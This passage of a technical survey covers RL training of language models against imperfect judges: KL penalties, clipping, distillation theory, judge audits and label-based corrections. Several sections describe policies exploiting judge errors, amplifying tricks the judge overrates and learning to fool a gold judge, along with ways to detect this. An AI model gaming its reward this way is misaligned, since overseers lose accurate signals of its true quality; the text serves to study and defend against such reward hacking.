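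Without a limit on the error, the guarantee no longer holds. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than at any exponential rate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the old policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the old one. When the extreme rewards come from errors, true quality may be no better than before.

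For example, suppose a response scores above t with probability 1/t². A policy can raise the probability of scores above 10,000 from one in 100 million to one in 1,000. This raises its average score by about 20, with a KL divergence of about 0.01. Raising the probability of scores above a million to one in 100,000 gives the same increase with a divergence of only about 0.00015. This strategy fails with a normal distribution, because high scores become rare so quickly that the same increase requires more divergence as the threshold rises.

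Kwa and colleagues prove that reducing β raises true quality without limit if the error and true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit. They doubt that real errors are independent of quality. The two reward models they tested appeared mostly light-tailed. One search for high-scoring text found a sequence so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the reward by only about 0.02. Scores from 0 to 5 can't have heavy tails, but a judge that uses this scale can still score a trick above a good answer.

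A stronger KL penalty can also do harm. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), raising β to 0.3 cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty preserves the old policy's ratio of right to wrong answers among those the checker accepts, which helps only if training would otherwise have lowered that ratio.

### Clipping and early stopping

GRPO clips token ratios, for example at 1.2, so that raising them further in the same step doesn't improve the objective. Even if every token stayed within that limit, 500 tokens would allow B = 91. Clipping doesn't enforce the limit, because updates for other tokens and prompts can still push a token's ratio past it through the shared weights.

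In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that clipping also restricts the wrong changes. Raising a token's probability from 0.00001 to 0.001 gives a ratio of 100 and triggers clipping, although very little probability moves. Lowering a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 moves far more, but its ratio of 0.81 can pass unclipped. They propose instead limiting total variation, which measures how much probability moves.

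For a faulty judge, the rare token may matter more. If it begins a trick that the judge overrates, increasing the token's probability a hundredfold can make the trick up to 100 times as frequent. A limit on total variation permits this because the increase adds at most about 0.001 to the average error. After another hundredfold increase, the trick could appear in 10% of responses. The safer limit depends on how many updates occur before someone tests the judge again.

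*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (GSPO, 2025) clips the T-th root of the likelihood ratio for a whole response of T tokens. Without the root, a few tokens could change the ratio dramatically. Cai and colleagues put GSPO's clipping range at around 0.0001, compared with 0.1 for GRPO. For a 500-token response, 0.0001 corresponds to B = 0.05 in one update, which is a useful limit, but 100 such updates allow B = 5. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) found nearly the same learning curves when GSPO kept the clipping but stopped weighting each response by its ratio, which suggests that GSPO works mainly by restraining updates.

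Li and colleagues' method discards a whole response if the divergence at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold. This is closer to what the theory requires, but the method checks only sampled responses, while the bounds take the maximum over every possible opening.

Early stopping limits the total change. With a frozen judge and scores between 0 and 1, each round of the exact update adds at most 1/β to B, so stopping after half the rounds halves the limit on the total change. But the training reward doesn't show when to stop. In a run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), the reward was still rising at step 1,302 while accuracy was falling, which only testing on held-out problems revealed.

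### Bounds assumed in theories of distillation

Some current theory assumes bounded likelihood ratios. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a student model that writes responses and learns from them, using the log-probabilities that several teacher models assign to its tokens as a reward. The theorem assumes that every teacher's token log-ratio to a fixed reference policy lies between −B and B. The total error over training grows with B²H², where H is the response length. It also grows with the number of possible responses, which makes the basic version of the theorem impractical for real text.

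The assumption is necessary because log-probabilities have no lower limit. The theory doesn't need it when the student learns from responses that the teachers write, because the training signal then consists of probabilities between 0 and 1.

The two methods also have different targets. Learning from the teachers' responses leads to a weighted average of their probabilities, while learning from their log-probabilities leads to a weighted geometric mean. With a geometric mean, a single teacher can make a response much less likely. In one of the paper's examples, an expert with 90% of the weight gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, and a misleading teacher has the other 10% of the weight. If the misleading teacher gives the right answer a probability of 10^−30, its probability under the geometric mean is about 6%, whereas the weighted average stays above 89% whatever probability the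 misleading teacher assigns.

Long responses cause another problem. In a second example, the expert chooses the right first token 99% of the time and stays confident after it, but guesses at random after a wrong one. The other teacher, with 10% of the weight, always guesses. The geometric mean gives extra probability to openings with many plausible continuations, and by the paper's formula the wrong first token becomes more likely than the right one once responses reach 68 tokens.

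A common way to limit extreme ratios is to clip them. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) raises any teacher-to-student ratio below 0.2 to 0.2 and sets no upper limit. The floor restricts how strongly the teacher can discourage a token.

### Moving toward a better teacher

A bounded likelihood ratio limits how much damage an update can do, but it doesn't guarantee that the update is an improvement. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, study self-distillation, in which the teacher is the same model as the student but has extra information in its prompt, such as an error message or a correct solution. They prove that an update can fail to improve the student even when it moves the student toward a better policy.

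A common training objective is to minimise KL(student ‖ teacher). Agrawal and colleagues show that an idealised small step on this objective raises average reward only if the reward and log(π_student/π_teacher) have negative covariance over the student's own responses. This means that the responses the student produces more often than the teacher would must tend to have lower rewards. This condition can fail even if the teacher's average reward is higher than the student's.

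Their counterexample has three responses, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. To put invented numbers on it, let the student give them 5%, 75% and 20%, and the teacher 50%, 1% and 49%. The teacher is better on average, at 0.505 against 0.425. The idealised update takes the student along the geometric path π_student^(1−η) · π_teacher^η, rescaled to add up to one:

| Distance moved, η | Reward 1 | Reward 0.5 | Reward 0 | Average reward |
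|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 75% | 20% | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 8% | 63% | 28% | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 28% | 16% | 56% | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 42% | 3% | 55% | 0.44 |
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 49% | 0.51 |

The teacher rarely gives the mediocre response, so the update quickly removes it and moves much of its probability to the bad one. A student that stops halfway is worse than when it started. A cautious limit on the size of the update is harmful here because it would stop the student at that point.

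Agrawal and colleagues prove that the forward cross-entropy objective avoids the dip. A small step on this objective moves the student toward a weighted average of its own policy and the teacher's, so the reward rises whenever the teacher is better than the student. The proof assumes that the student can represent this direction and that the update doesn't change which partial responses the student produces. Their guarantee for a full training run drops the second assumption but requires a finite coefficient based on likelihood ratios, and it weakens as that coefficient and the response length grow.

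Experiments suggest that the wrong direction is also a practical problem. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, retested SDPO, a method that uses the first objective, on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. The original tests had used the same problems for training and evaluation, so they held out half of the problems. The table shows changes in accuracy after 200 steps, averaged over four seeds, in percentage points:

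| Model | SDPO, training problems | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +23.1 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +22.5 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B | +18.3 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

Adhinarta and colleagues also prove that distillation and reinforcement learning push the student in the same direction if the teacher is the exact solution of the training objective for a right-or-wrong reward. On the Qwen3 models, SDPO's updates aligned less well than GRPO's with the direction that would raise reward on held-out problems, and often pointed away from it. The prompted teachers were therefore not close to that exact solution.

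Agrawal and colleagues report that their method scores 48.2% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 46.7% for SDPO and 40.5% for GRPO. But they held out tests and apparently not problems, so the comparison doesn't show whether the gain extends to new problems.

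## How to measure a judge during training, and what outside checks add

The guarantees for judges depend on quantities that change during training: the judge's error on the policy's own responses, the gaps between the judge's scores, and the likelihood ratio between the current policy and an earlier one. A developer can estimate all of these from samples during training, and some without knowing which responses are right. The audit and worked numbers below are new calculations unless a source is named.

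### Measurements with and without labels

| Measurement | What it tests | Needs true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tied scores within each prompt | Margin on the judge's score | No |
| Disagreement between repeated calls | Random error | No |
| Spread of log-ratios since the last audit | Whether the last audit still applies | No |
| Gap between training judge and gold judge | Exploitation of the training judge | No, but needs a better judge |
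| False-positive and false-negative rates on current samples | Youden's index, J | Yes |
| Correlation of score and quality within prompts | Whether the judge picks better responses | Yes |

Exact ties can be identified without labels, but near-ties can't, because whether a score gap is too small to trust depends on the size of the judge's error. Repeated calls to the judge reveal the part of that error that varies between calls, but not a bias that is the same in every call. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that on 43% of pairs, a judge preferred a given response with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, which a single stored verdict would hide.

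The log-ratios show when old labels are no longer useful. A developer can reuse old labels by weighting each labeled response by π_new/π_old. If the log-ratios of whole responses are roughly normal with standard deviation σ, then n old labels are about as informative as n · e^(−σ²) new ones. So 400 old labels are equivalent to about 311 new ones at σ = 0.5, 147 at σ = 1 and 7 at σ = 2. Even when σ is small, the old labels contain no information about a trick that the old policy's sample didn't include.

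A growing gap between the two judges' average scores suggests that the policy is exploiting the training judge. A small gap is weaker evidence that it isn't, since the policy trained by Liu and colleagues also learned to fool the gold judge.

### A small audit

Suppose a developer samples one response to each of 400 prompts from the current policy, and experts find 200 right and 200 wrong. The judge accepts 168 of the right ones and 67 of the wrong ones. Its true-positive rate is 84%, its false-positive rate is 33.5%, and J is 0.505. The standard error of J is

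√(0.84 · 0.16 / 200 + 0.335 · 0.665 / 200) = 0.042

which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.59. J is clearly positive, but a second audit of this size would have to find it about 0.12 lower before the drop exceeded sampling error.

The audit becomes less precise as the policy improves. If 95% of responses are right, a sample of 400 includes only about 20 wrong ones, and the interval for J widens to ±0.21. Sampling several responses per prompt also reduces precision. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which a checker's failures had a correlation of 0.53 within groups of eight. At that correlation, 400 responses in 50 groups give about as much precision as 85 independent ones.

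A random sample will often miss a rare trick. If one response in 1,000 contains the trick, a sample of 400 will include an example only 33% of the time. A trick is dangerous because the judge overrates it, so the developer can have the judge score 5,000 responses and ask experts to check the ten highest. In the earlier rare-trick example, this would find the trick more than 99% of the time. The developer has to exclude these ten labels from the estimate of J because they come from a biased sample.

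Between audits, the acceptance rate can reveal a change in the judge without extra work. With the error rates above, no mixture of right and wrong responses can produce an acceptance rate above 84%, so if the judge starts accepting 90%, its error rates have changed. A rise that stays below 84% doesn't show whether the judge has changed, because a better policy and a more lenient judge both raise the rate.

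### Why accuracy on a fixed test set predicts little

A judge's error rates can depend on which model wrote the responses and how hard the problems are. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. It also rejected 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% of those to the easiest. The study compared different models, not stages of one training run, so it only suggests how error rates change as a policy improves. Gupta and Joshi also cite a checker that was far more accurate than a rule-based one on fixed data but raised the trained policy's score by only 0.8 points.

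Test sets can mislead even when the responses come from the right source, because pooling responses across prompts can hide a judge's weakness at comparing responses to the same prompt, as it did for certainty scores. In Landesberg's best-of-four study, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores over all responses, which many developers would accept. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and GPT-5's choices achieved only 21% of the possible gain.

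Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. These figures imply that such differences, which don't help in choosing among answers to one prompt, account for about 0.41 of the 0.47. GRPO's group baseline would also remove these differences, though Landesberg did not train any policies.

The pattern held for five other judges on 500 of the prompts:

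| Judge | Correlation, all responses | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

A simple model explains why the last two columns nearly match. Suppose score and quality are jointly normal within each prompt, with correlation r. On standardised scales, a response's expected quality is r times its score. Choosing the highest-scoring response therefore raises expected quality r times as much as choosing the highest-quality response, however many responses there are.

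The within-prompt correlation doesn't always match the share of the possible gain that a judge achieves. In a pilot with four responses per prompt from a single model, the setup closest to training, the correlation was 0.70 overall and 0.29 within prompts, but the judge achieved only 2.2% of the possible gain. The pilot had just 24 prompts, and the judge rated 69% of pairs as ties.

Easy comparisons make a judge look better than it is. Adding a deliberately bad response raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share of the gain from 21% to 67%, though the judge was no better at separating similar answers. Recalibrating the scores also raised the overall correlation, by about 23% on average, but left the choices almost unchanged because it preserves the order of the scores.

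Landesberg also tested ways to choose which prompts to send to a better judge when the budget covers a quarter of them. Picking the prompts with the smallest lead achieved 5% of the best possible improvement over random picks, because the lead was zero on nearly every prompt. Asking the judge for a confidence interval and picking the prompts with the widest intervals achieved 26%.

### Measuring improvement against a null

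Even with a perfect checker, a model can appear to improve when nothing has changed. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) evaluated Qwen3-8B twice on 200 mathematics problems without training it in between, taking one greedy response to each problem. In the second run, the model failed nine problems it had solved in the first and solved six it had failed. Most such changes came from how the server batched requests. In a separate test, sending requests one at a time cut changed verdicts from 16 to 4.

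Some studies count a problem as new ability if the base model never solved it in many attempts and the trained model solves it at least once. With 128 attempts, 7 of 25 competition problems met this criterion when the base model was evaluated a second time without any training. The model solved each of them only once, so requiring two right answers would have excluded all seven. But when Xu and colleagues compared eleven evaluations of the same untrained model in every ordered pair, 5.8% of the problems unsolved in the first evaluation still passed the stricter test in the second.

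Their replacement pools all eleven evaluations, for a total of 1,408 attempts per problem. It then applies an exact statistical test to each problem and controls the false discovery rate. It detected no gains on evaluations of the untrained model that they had left out of the pool.

They used the test to compare training methods on 22 problems that the base model had solved at most five times. Fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model improved results on 8 to 11 of them, while three forms of self-training improved results on at most two. One of the three kept only solutions whose final answers matched the answer key, so access to right answers was not enough to produce the same gains. The comparison was inconclusive on the ten problems that the base model had never solved. Self-training also made the model worse on roughly 90 to 105 of 1,163 problems chosen for medium difficulty, compared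 with 8 expected from noise.

A judge audit can use the same control. If the developer includes fresh samples from the frozen starting policy in every audit, any trend in the results for those samples must come from noise or a change in the measurement.

Such controls are uncommon. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies of systems described as recursively self-improving. Of these, 60% tested the result on tasks that weren't used to select changes, and 22% audited at least two complete reruns. Chen, Zhu and Zheng also require a grader that doesn't share the training judge's systematic errors, which new tasks alone cannot provide.

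### How many labels a judge can save

Judge verdicts can make an audit cheaper if a few true labels correct their bias. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, study how much cheaper. The basic estimate of a model's accuracy combines n labelled responses with a much larger number N that have only verdicts:

accuracy ≈ average verdict on the N + average of (true label − verdict) on the n

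The second term removes the judge's average bias. With unlimited verdicts and the best weighting of verdicts and labels, each label gives as much precision as 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used without the judge, where ρ is the correlation between verdict and truth. They prove that no unbiased estimator can do better if the labelled responses are a random sample, verdicts and labels are yes or no, and the estimator treats the judge as a black box. In the audit above, ρ² is 0.26, so the 400 labels give as much precision as about 543 would alone, and the margin of error on the policy's accuracy falls from 4.9 to 4.2 points.

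The main theorem assumes that the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. Under these assumptions, ρ² is at most 0.5, so adding the judge's verdicts can at most double the effective number of labels.

A short argument gives a slightly stronger bound. A judge that accepted everything would agree with the truth exactly as often as the model is right. A judge that does no better must therefore be wrong in at least half of its rejections. Let u and v be the shares of right responses among those the judge accepts and rejects, and b the model's accuracy. The two assumptions make both u and v at least one half. The variance that remains once the verdict is known is the average of u(1 − u) and v(1 − v), weighted by how often the judge accepts and rejects, and this is at least (1 − b)/2. Dividing by the original variance, b(1 − b), gives

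1 − ρ² ≥ 1/(2b)

so a label is worth at most 2b labels. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the limit is 1.6.

In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering, and choosing which responses to label can sometimes save more.

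Dorner and colleagues also show that high agreement does not guarantee a small bias. A judge with 90% agreement can overrate one checkpoint by 10 points and underrate another by 10, so it can rank them in the wrong order even if their true accuracies differ by almost 20 points.

The theorem is about evaluation, specifically estimating a model's average accuracy without bias. Training instead needs reward differences with the right sign between responses to the same prompt. A bias shared by all those responses cancels out, and a judge with random errors and a positive J can improve a policy that is already more accurate than the judge. The theorem therefore does not limit how far a policy can surpass its judge or how many labels training can save.

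### Proofs and labels during training

In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using an exact checker on every second step prevented collapse, but few tasks have an exact checker. Some evidence suggests that training needs less correction than the error rate of its rewards implies. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) compared updates from majority votes with updates from true answers on five models. The two kinds of update agreed as closely as two independent updates from true answers did. A prompt's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in that prompt's output, and the gradient errors from different prompts pointed in unrelated directions, so they largely cancelled over a batch.

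This agreement holds only for single updates, and training on true answers still gave better final results. Collapse is also hard to predict. A predictor in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), computed before training, ranked runs by risk. But it predicted the outcome correctly no more often than a rule that always predicts collapse, so a developer still has to monitor each run.

One way to stop wrong majorities is to demand a proof. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, had the policy write eight responses per mathematics problem and sent the most common answer to Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. If the proof succeeded, responses with that answer earned the reward. If it failed, the majority answer earned a small penalty, and the others earned more the more common they were among themselves. The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks:

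| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| LLM judge | 34.0 | 30.9 | 41.6 |
| Proof-gated majority | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| True answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

Of the answers the proof check accepted, 84.5% were right, compared with 75.9% of those the LLM judge accepted. The proof check can still accept wrong answers because Lean checks only the formal statement it receives, and other software may have translated the problem wrongly.

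An ablation casts some doubt on the size of the gains. One variant rewarded the majority answer even when the proof failed. The paper's formula makes this reward identical to plain majority voting, yet the variant scored up to 7.3 points lower. Chance or an unreported difference between the runs must explain that gap, which is larger than the 0.9 to 2.8 point improvement from proofs.

Weaker checks can help if they aren't the sole basis for a decision. Gupta and Joshi report that *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a verifier for which only 25% to 39% of accepted answers were correct. Giving the accepted answers more weight in the vote beat unweighted voting on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but discarding the rejected answers made results worse.

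Buying true answers for some problems is another option. Wang and colleagues, who had traced collapse to wrong majority labels, bought answers for 20% of problems and compared ways of choosing them. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks:

| True answers | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
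| 20%, where corrections change most | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| 20%, CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

The third row ranks problems by the distance between two lists of GRPO advantages, one computed from the true answer and one from the majority answer. The distance is zero when the majority answer is right. Suppose instead that five of eight responses share a wrong answer. If the other three are right, using the true answer reverses every advantage, and the distance is 5.7. If all eight are wrong, using the true answer sets every advantage to zero, and the distance is 2.8. This ranking requires every true answer in advance, so it is a benchmark for other methods rather than a practical method.

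The CARE method predicts the distance with small classifiers trained on the answers obtained so far. Simpler signals are less useful. *RESTRAIN* (2025) found that the chance that the majority answer is right falls almost linearly as its vote count falls. But in tests by Wang and colleagues, obtaining answers where the votes were most divided did little better than obtaining none.

CARE's advantage comes partly from better targeting and partly from dropping problems whose majority labels look unreliable. The other methods train on all problems. The smallest model gained nothing from perfectly targeted answers as long as the remaining wrong labels stayed in the training data. Training only on problems with acquired answers, even when those problems were chosen at random, worked better than adding the rest with majority labels. With answers for 40% of problems, CARE matched full labelling on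 the smallest model.

### Reference solutions as a teacher for the judge

Checking a solution's final answer can show that the solution is wrong, but not where it goes wrong. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) uses complete reference solutions to teach a verifier to find the mistake. One copy of the model criticises an attempted solution with the reference available, and another copy learns to produce the same criticism without the reference, so the verifier needs no references after training.

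They tested it in a loop where a generator revises its solution after each rejection, for up to 20 rounds. An untrained verifier's scores rose over the rounds while accuracy stalled. On hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B reached 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with the untrained one. On the hardest science problems, the figures were 21.0% and 2.1%. Training the verifier only to give correct verdicts helped little, so most of the benefit came from learning to criticise.

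The verifier also helped train the generator. Ordinary reinforcement learning had stopped improving one generator at 36.7% accuracy on the hard mathematics problems. Further training inside the loop raised its first-attempt accuracy, before any feedback, to 47.7%.

Much of that gain did not depend on reference solutions. On the hard and hardest problems combined, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 31.2% with the trained verifier and to 29.8% when the generator criticised its own work. After 20 rounds of revision, the gap was larger, with the trained verifier at 43.3% and self-criticism at 39.4%. Wu and Raghunathan describe the self-criticism version as using no reference solutions, but its reward still came from comparing final answers with an answer key.
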